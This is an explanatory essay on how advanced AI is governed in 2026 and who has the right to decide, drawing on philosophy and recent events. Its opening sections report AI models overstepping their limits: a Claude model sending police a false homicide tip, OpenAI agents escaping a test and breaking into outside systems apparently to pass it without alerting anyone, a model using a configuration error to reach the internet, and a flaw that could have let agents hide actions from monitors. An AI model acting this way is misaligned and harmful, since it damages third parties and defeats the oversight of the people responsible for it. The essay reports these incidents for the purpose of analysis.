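# How advanced AI should be governed, and who should decide

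## What is being decided about AI, and who decides it now

AI governance means all the rules, institutions and pressures by which people make decisions about artificial intelligence and answer for them. In 2026 it mainly concerns a small group of companies that train general models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, code and images and can then write, reason, program and operate other software. The executives and researchers at these companies make decisions that affect people who have no dealings with them. Governments, investors, courts and voters have recently begun to ask for a say in these decisions, but so far they have gained little.

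When John McCarthy and three colleagues sought funding for the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that gave AI its name, they listed only technical problems. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the proposal contains nothing about jobs, incomes or economic power. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement on those subjects. They wrote that within ten years AI may drive an economic change "larger than the Industrial Revolution", and that this change would take far less time than the Industrial Revolution did.

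### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the term is defined by AI's effects, people can use it without agreeing on what intelligence is or whether machines have it. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general models at a given time. In 2026 these include at least OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

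Governance includes regulation, which public authorities impose by law and back with penalties, but it also includes decisions made outside the state. An AI company's board governs AI when it dismisses the chief executive, as do investors when they attach conditions to their funding and employees when they threaten to quit.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". Whose intentions those should be is a question for governance. One incident raised both kinds of problem. In July 2026, during an automated test, a model from Anthropic's Claude family sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had instructed the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly barred it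 from submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). This was a failure of alignment, because the model did something nobody at the company wanted. Anthropic discovered the incident in late September and told the police in October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Governance covers who must be told about such an incident, how soon, and what penalty a company faces for reporting late. Solving either problem would not solve the other, because a model that does exactly what its owner intends can still serve an owner with bad intentions.

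### A short chronology

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company and a stated public purpose. The non-profit formally kept control. In July 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, escaped from a test at OpenAI and intruded into outside systems. OpenAI paused part of its training that summer and paused again in September. On 29 September the heads of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which an Associated Press report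 carried by WPXI describes as a voluntary agreement that relies largely on internal and external auditors. The Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of early November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to AI data centres helped to shape key races. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

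The July intrusions led to much of the rest. The agents attacked several outside systems, apparently to pass a test. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The National Law Review reports that no agent alerted a researcher and that the agents' developer did not notice the attack until one of the targets began tracking it. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

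In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models, used teams of agents to look for ways out of its closed environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The company said the halt lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards,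 but they had not verified the fixes.

### Who takes which decision

Six decisions matter most: what to train, how fast to go, which values and refusals to build into a model, when to release it, who may use it, and who shares the money. *Direction-setting* means choosing what AI is built, how fast, with what values and for whom, as distinct from preventing particular harms. AI developers make most of these choices internally.

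A company's executives and senior researchers decide what to train. OpenAI's most consequential such choice of 2026 was to keep working towards an automated AI researcher, a system that would advance AI itself under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target. OpenAI argues in the same document that whether and how to go further should depend on informed democratic choices, yet no legislature voted on the target. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. It also mentions that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A law or a court judgment could one day take part of this decision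 away from the companies.

Each company also sets its own speed. OpenAI presents both of its 2026 pauses as its own decisions. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, then unreleased, because early evidence suggested the model had critical skill at cyberattack. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount given to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the drop, and the total hardly changed. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has slowed work on one model while its research as a whole continues at much the same scale.

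Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explicitly claimed this decision for his company. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to "business or political pressure", in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, that means resisting elected governments as well as shareholders. Shareholders have little formal power over him, because the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing power that it has a strong reason to use it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it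 for computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year. The pressure is not immediate, since about $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due within twelve months and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Nobody decides how fast the AI industry as a whole moves. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world ought to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, in a passage that Scientific American quotes. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei asked developers everywhere to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic's leaders presumably made an appeal because no one has the authority to slow or pause development across the industry.

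AI developers write the rules for how their models should behave, including what values they should have and what they should refuse to do. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. Large customers can push back. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the terms on which the armed forces might use its models, and the public learned of their negotiations mainly because of that dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic had also cooperated with the government, placing half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help with offensive cyber operations.

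Developers have decided when to release their models, though the state is gradually becoming involved. In the summer of 2026, Amodei proposed that every model above a set amount of computing power should undergo outside testing, with legal authority to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive models up to 30 days before release. Görgen, who summarises both plans, objects that the companies to be regulated were designing their own regulators. He also describes a June executive order that scheduled a federal process for reviewing frontier models before their release to trusted partners.

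The US government has overruled a developer most plainly on access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The bar extended to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Görgen attributes the withdrawal to the executive order, but Bloomberg's account is safer because a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter. According to Görgen, federal agencies were themselves using Mythos that summer to help protect critical infrastructure.

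No industry rule or consensus settles how AI developers should share the wealth they expect to gain, and the owners make their own offers. Shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new fund for public benefit. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compares this with rival proposals from Altman, who would give the government a stake in OpenAI, and Musk, who would give shares to children. In each case, a company or its chief executive chose the amount and the recipient.

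The federal government has also made demands of AI companies. When Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip and other misconduct by its models, the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on advanced AI, said that companies must report such incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional". Less than two weeks earlier, the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

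*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with people contributing less and less. It has not happened in full. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) treats it as possible but not inevitable, and reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day in its research organisation in mid-August.

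Both companies were measuring themselves, and both sell the tools they measured. Their own reports also contain reasons for caution. Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

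In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, people set the direction of the research by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, and Claude agents did nearly everything else, including designing every experiment they ran. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and it measured how much of that gap was recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

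It is uncertain whether that last part will stay with people. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the test shows that the models' suggestions are improving, but not that models have better judgement than researchers.

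The question of who decides is pressing because the more work AI systems do, the fewer people any decision has to pass through and the less time outsiders have to react. The National Law Review also warns that the system now in use may come to make the most consequential decisions about the next one, leaving a human supervisor little to approve. Legislatures move slowly by comparison. The U.S. Congress elected in November 2026 sits until January 2029, and OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher falls within that term.

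## What it would mean to steer AI towards a better future

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 each responded to a particular danger, as did the Super Intelligence Force's demand that companies report incidents. More such dangers are coming. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes security flaws that frontier models had found in core internet infrastructure that autumn, and expects another urgent matter the next month and another after that. Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI but was giving personal views, thinks people will write much of AI policy amid these emergencies. *The Silent Consensus* instead asks where things are heading.

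Setting a direction for AI means choosing between outcomes that may all be free of disaster, so these choices would remain even if people handled every emergency well. Harm prevention, by contrast, tries to stop bad events, and an investigator can usually establish afterwards whether one happened. Suppose that developers keep every model under control and no one builds a weapon with one, but a few hundred shareholders collect nearly all the gains, and the best models are used to sell things instead of to study disease. People would have steered this world badly even though it had no accident. The same decision often affects both safety and direction. For example, slower development lowers the risk of losing control but also postpones whatever medicines faster development would have brought.

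### Surviving and flourishing

Judging whether people have steered AI badly requires a standard of success. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, while flourishing refers to how good the future is if people survive.

MacAskill illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own beliefs. In his example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century, and a future in which it survives will be worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. The expected value is the product of the two, or 8 percent of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72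 points, which is 36 times as large. In general, if S is the chance of survival and F is the fraction of the best future that survivors can expect, the second gain is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)] times the first, so it is larger whenever S is greater than F.

The result depends on F. MacAskill thinks F is low because the best futures are a narrow target, so even a society like ours without its most glaring flaws could fall radically short of them. If a reader instead thinks such a society would have 90 percent of what matters, and keeps the 80 percent chance of survival, the ratio is about 0.44 and survival becomes the larger problem. No measurement can settle which view is right. MacAskill also accepts that it is unclear how much anyone can do now to improve the long-run future, calls this the strongest argument against the approach, and claims only that the two kinds of work deserve priority of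 the same order. Work on improving the future would include preventing small groups from seizing power, and giving advanced AI good values and a willingness to accept correction.

### A list for people who disagree

People with different moral and political views will not agree on a value for F. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) tries to avoid this problem by asking which way policy should move from wherever a person already stands. The paper assumes, without arguing for it, that superintelligence may arrive this century. If someone now gives weight X to a goal such as economic equality, then in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, they should give it a new weight, f(X), where the function f depends on Y. A socialist and a libertarian will start and end with different weights, but if f has a similar shape for both, they can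 agree on the direction of the change. The paper calls this a vector field, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. From these directions it derives a list of desiderata, or desirable qualities, in four groups.

They use *efficiency* to cover the size of the gains. Policy should lead to safe superintelligence and bring its benefits soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of them. Developers should have good safety techniques and reasons to use them. Institutions should withstand rapid change without chaos. If a failure to coordinate globally would otherwise be catastrophic, for example over a cheap technology that could destroy humanity, someone should be able to stabilise the world in time, perhaps through intensive surveillance or a single authority at the top of the world order.

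*Allocation* is about who gets what. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefit. Bostrom and his co-authors also ask for "epsilon-magnanimity", which means that a minute fraction of total resources should go to values that take few resources to satisfy and that few people oppose. They calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold. At that level of wealth, whether the rich give 1 percent or 10 percent matters less than whether they give anything at all. The last item in the group is continuity, which means that wealth and power should neither concentrate nor change hands more than necessary.

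The *population* group deals with digital minds. If some AI systems can suffer, people could mistreat vast numbers of them without noticing, and policy should prevent that. Policy should also govern the creation of new minds, because someone who copied a digital voter a million times could swamp an electorate.

Finally, under *process*, the paper calls for decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding, institutions that can revise old norms, and the ability either to act fast or to slow development until slower institutions can cope. It gives consent as an example of a norm to revise. If a system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's agreement to a deal would no longer show that the deal was acceptable.

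The list's items have no weights, and some of them conflict, such as speed and caution. A world authority strong enough to stabilise everything comes close to the concentration of power that continuity is supposed to rule out. Continuity also favours people who are well placed today, so it is less neutral than it looks. Bostrom and colleagues themselves observe that, disruption aside, if everyone swapped positions at random, the poor could expect to gain at the expense of elites. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's commentary, criticises them for repeatedly calling the list incomplete without indicating how much they think it covers. The list is still useful for finding what a proposal has left out, but rarely for choosing between two proposals.

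### Keeping options open

A more modest standard is only to avoid choices that people cannot take back. MacAskill argues that we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He prefers to aim for *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful procedures for major decisions. In practice, this means accepting a fairly serious mistake that people can correct in order to avoid a smaller one that they cannot. For example, a government could repeal an unwise tax on computing power, but it could not take back decisions it had handed to a system that no one can switch off.

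Caution also causes irreversible losses. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might free people from ageing, so anyone who wants to live a very long time, or wants people now alive to survive, may care a great deal about whether it arrives in time. People who die during a delay lose their options permanently. Keeping the future open therefore still requires weighing one loss against another. It also requires power, because someone has to stop other people from closing options off.

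### Fair principles under disagreement

Each of these standards has sincere opponents. For this reason, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines. Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to start from what different traditions already share, most obviously human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know what position in society they will occupy. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

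These methods may give different answers. Shared human rights rule out AI-assisted torture but give almost no guidance on how fast to build the next model. Voting can produce an answer about speed, but someone must first decide who votes. Who has the right to decide is a separate question from what a fair decision would be.

The veil of ignorance had practical force when Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2018, because nobody knew who would build superintelligence or where. Most people, they argue, would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. Self-interest alone then gives nearly everyone a reason to agree in advance to share both wealth and power. That reason weakens as it becomes clearer who is likely to win. By late 2026 a handful of companies were plainly ahead, and their owners had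 less reason to agree to share than anyone had in 2018.

### Whether there is a direction to set

Perhaps no one needs to steer AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Adoption moves only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, training and rules, so the two researchers expect the large effects to unfold over decades. In that time, hospitals, courts, firms and regulators would each work out how to use and control AI in their own field. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They warn that confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power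 and create single points of failure.

Economists have an older argument for the same conclusion. Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner can gather it. Nobody knows in advance what AI is good for. Many developers trying different things, with customers free to leave, will learn more about this than a committee would, and one developer's bad guess will ruin its own company rather than a civilisation.

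The argument about adoption is a good one, but some effects of AI come before adoption. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no customer had adopted them. The flaws Ball describes affect everyone who relies on the internet, including people who have never used a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that companies dealt with both through ordinary security work, which is what resilience means, but that answer holds only as long as the shocks remain small enough to absorb.

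Markets reveal what buyers will pay for. The girl in Azerbaijan is not a buyer, and no price reflects the risk she bears. Trial and error works only if the trials are independent and somebody survives the errors. A few companies write the documents that govern how the leading models behave, so a mistake in one of those documents reaches all of that company's users at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore an argument against choosing a single destination for AI, which MacAskill also opposes. People still have to choose the limits within which everyone experiments. Leaving this to competition is one such choice, and governments have to maintain that competition, since a developer that gets far enough ahead can buy the others or shut them out.

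### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want limits as well as safeguards because they believe even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In a post accompanying the statement, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

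By then, Altman and Brockman had already made several choices about the direction of AI. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which rules out the permanent ban that Senator Sanders wants. They favour several competing developers over a race with one winner. They want people to stay in charge, and had already rejected a gradual handover of control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Many people would make the same choices, but a company made these before it put the remaining question to society.

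OpenAI has shifted its position on halting AI development. Its earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* held that permanently stopping the development of AI generally smarter than humans was neither possible nor desirable. Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The two positions are compatible if humanity can keep that control, but if it cannot, only the newer one implies that OpenAI should stop.

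They name perplexity as the yardstick, which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that came i-th, its log-perplexity over N tokens is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e to the power L. Lower scores mean better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability placed on the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent between GPT-3.5 and that later model.

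Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity could therefore halt a developer at a chosen point, but it would not show what abilities a model would gain beyond that point.

The tripwire has gaps, several of which Pachocki lists himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved greatly through reasoning and later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that improvement, so OpenAI has good reason to want to use it alongside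 other evaluations. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement unless the company shares the data. Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

A deeper difficulty is that perplexity compares one model with another, while Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people. They would need a way to convert a score into a distance from human ability, and a way to tell when human abilities have grown enough to justify a looser limit. A single score also can't capture what a model is for or who gains from it. The two principles address safety and pace, but not allocation or the treatment of digital minds, which are among the desiderata of Bostrom and his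 co-authors.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Altman and Brockman specify only that the test for passing the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary under the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a developer that could not show adequate monitoring would have to stop. But this would hold only if someone other than the developer judged the evidence, and the proposal doesn't say who would.

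It is also unclear how society would give its answer. In May 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman's post of November 2026 calls the matter "a very deep question" and names no body that would settle it. OpenAI also reserves some of the decision for itself. In *Our principles*, it says it can imagine periods when it would have to trade away some empowerment, which Altman and Brockman say AI should maximise. It promises to be open about such changes but does not offer anyone a vote on them. In *Introducing AI Futures*, the company also holds that no company or oligopoly should control the basic architecture of human society. If a few frontier developers agreed among themselves on a ceiling for machine intelligence,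 that would be hard to reconcile with this principle unless someone outside the group had the power to reject it.

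## What gives anyone the right to decide

Even if a few developers chose the right limit for machine intelligence, everyone else could still fairly ask who had put them in charge. This is a question of *legitimacy*, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, contrasts Magistrate Smith, who is allowed to decide someone's bail conditions, with Joe, who is not. Joe may know the law better than Smith and might choose the same conditions, but he has no right to impose them.

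### Competence, legality and popularity

Joe has the competence to decide well but lacks legitimacy. Legality and popularity are also different from legitimacy. A developer that trains a dangerous model in a country with no law on the subject acts legally, but perhaps only because the legislature has not yet considered the issue. A court may legitimately acquit someone whom nearly everyone wants in prison, and a company's happy customers cannot give it the right to endanger other people.

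People can also believe that a decision is legitimate when it isn't. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman credit this to having a voice, but concede that participants may have discovered that the division was already the best available. The experiment measured perceived fairness, which a company could also raise by holding a consultation it meant to ignore. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) recommends democratic systems to companies for decisions in several critical areas, partly because they generate "legitimacy and buy-in" at a lower cost than a forced reorganisation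 or a loss of public trust. A company that wanted only the buy-in could hold a sham consultation instead.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about European integration, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from people participating, usually through elections, so that decisions follow from what they want. *Output legitimacy* comes from decisions that solve people's problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including its openness, transparency and whether decision-makers must account for what they do.

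A cap on the capabilities of new models would have input legitimacy if candidates debated it in an election and the winners passed it. METR and Redwood Research added some throughput legitimacy when they examined OpenAI's internal systems after the July intrusions, but they would have added more if they had also verified the company's fixes. A developer whose models find flaws in internet infrastructure in time for engineers to repair them can claim output legitimacy, because everyone who uses the internet benefits.

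Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and the reverse, but that a better process cannot make up for a lack of either. A developer that published every safety test would still be building models that nobody outside the company had asked for, so its claim to a right to decide would rest mainly on results.

### The argument against the developers

Critics who think that results are not enough usually have some version of this argument in mind:

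1. By building frontier AI, developers impose serious risks and large changes on people who have not agreed to them.
2. Nobody has the right to impose such risks and changes unless the people affected have authorised it, or have received a justification that they can challenge.
3. Developers have neither obtained this authorisation nor given this justification.
4. Their control over frontier AI is therefore illegitimate as it stands.

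A developer could accept the whole argument and try to earn the right it lacks. The conclusion doesn't imply that developers choose badly, that they should stop, or that governments should own them.

### Whether developers impose anything (premise 1)

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a February 2023 blog post that the risks "could be extraordinary" and that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, as quoted in Vox's *Can you safely build something that may kill you?* Some of the harm has already reached outsiders. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations had not volunteered for its tests.

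However, firms have always changed society without asking permission, and much of what they do to outsiders wrongs nobody. A bakery may lose half its trade when another opens across the street, but its owner had no claim to those customers. Premise 1 should therefore cover only effects that people have a claim against, such as losing their lives, having their systems broken into, or living under rules that someone else made for them. Some job losses from AI may be more like the bakery's lost trade.

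Carmakers endangered strangers, and nobody held a vote before the first car went on sale. But legislatures and courts, not carmakers, decided how much danger pedestrians had to accept, by setting speed limits, requiring licences and letting injured people sue. AI developers could reasonably ask for the same patience while the law catches up. However, legislatures and courts had time to learn from car accidents, so the comparison fails where one mistake would be irreversible, or where AI systems improve their successors faster than a legislature can respond.

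Another defence is that customers choose AI products freely. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues that markets and civil society give people more of what they want than central decisions do, because individuals and communities can make different choices. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about a kind of democracy in which the majority imposes its idea of the good life on minorities. Both are good reasons to let people choose their own AI assistant and decide what to ask it. But customers can consent only to what happens to them. The Philadelphia police, for example, would have received Claude's false tip even if they had never bought anything from Anthropic.

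### Whether imposing risk needs permission (premise 2)

Developers may use their models because they own them. Property rights therefore explain why Anthropic controls Claude and its competitors don't, but not why strangers should bear the risks that Claude creates. Someone who owns dynamite, for example, may not store it under a neighbour's bedroom. Even Robert Nozick, one of the best-known modern defenders of property rights, allowed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may prohibit some risky activities if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

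If imposing a risk required the consent of every person exposed to it, nobody could drive. Premise 2 therefore allows a community to give permission collectively, as it does through traffic law. A developer can also satisfy the premise by justifying the risk instead, but having a good argument in private isn't enough. The people at risk must hear the argument and be able to respond, and the developer must face consequences if the argument is bad.

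The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the premise more fully in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. To govern is to set, carry out and enforce the norms by which an institution works. By that definition, a company that decides which requests its chatbot will refuse is governing its users.

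Lazar asks what such power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good aims answer only the first question. For the second, Lazar requires limits on the power, rules that people know in advance, and ways to challenge decisions and replace decision-makers. For the third, the people governed must have authorised the holders through democratic processes. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for how power is used, and calls the right to decide "authority". Lazar argues that one-way power threatens people's liberty, their standing as equals and their ability to shape their common life. Authorisation restores the last two, because the powerful then depend on the people they govern.

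Lazar adds that people cannot authorise what is hidden from them. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. A constable who orders a resident to pick up litter cannot show that the resident has any reason to obey. Similarly, voters could hardly authorise a developer's internal limits on its models if the developer kept them secret.

Most of this concerns people whom a company governs. A hospital that an escaped agent breaks into is not under the company's rules, but Lazar's account of liberty still covers it, because liberty in his account includes protection from the *risk* of wrongful interference as well as from the interference itself.

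### Whose permission

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. If only Californians voted on releasing a model skilled at cyberattack, people elsewhere would notice nothing if they refused, but could be in danger if they agreed, as could everyone with a bank account. To avoid the circularity, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, he considers limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

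Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters greatly to all four, but none of them gets a vote. The principle that affected people should have a say is more plausible if it covers only effects they have a claim against. This leaves a manageable group for most technologies, but almost everyone for frontier AI, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, not only in the developers' home countries.

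The result is awkward, but it follows from the size of the danger that developers describe. It doesn't require a global referendum on each training run. Someone with a claim might be owed a vote, a representative, a warning or compensation, depending on the stakes and what is feasible.

### Whether obeying the law is enough (premise 3)

Developers can answer that they obey valid law, through which a democratic public ordinarily gives permission. Airlines and drug companies impose risks under rules made by elected governments, and they aren't expected to win a referendum as well. Some advocates of democratic AI accept much of this argument. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that a system does not dominate people if their elected government ordered it, though it may still oppress a minority whose views the government ignored.

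American law mostly permits frontier development by not addressing it. A legislature's silence is a kind of permission if its members have considered the matter and could still change their minds in time. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) doubts that this has happened, describing executives and officials who make high-stakes decisions in private meetings while companies fill the gap left by Congress. On this account, the Accord of 29 September reflects what the administration chose to permit, without a decision by Congress or a public vote.

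Premise 3 is therefore truer of some decisions than of others. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, an arm of an elected government decided who could have access, whether or not the order was a good one. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher involved no comparable government decision.

Existing institutions may also be enough in principle. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls don't answer a real demand for legitimacy and that wider participation would overlap with existing governance. It would also use resources in a way that leads to injustice, he argues, because the most marginalised people have the least time and money to take part. He adds that it would create moral oversights of its own and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices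 that prompt it.

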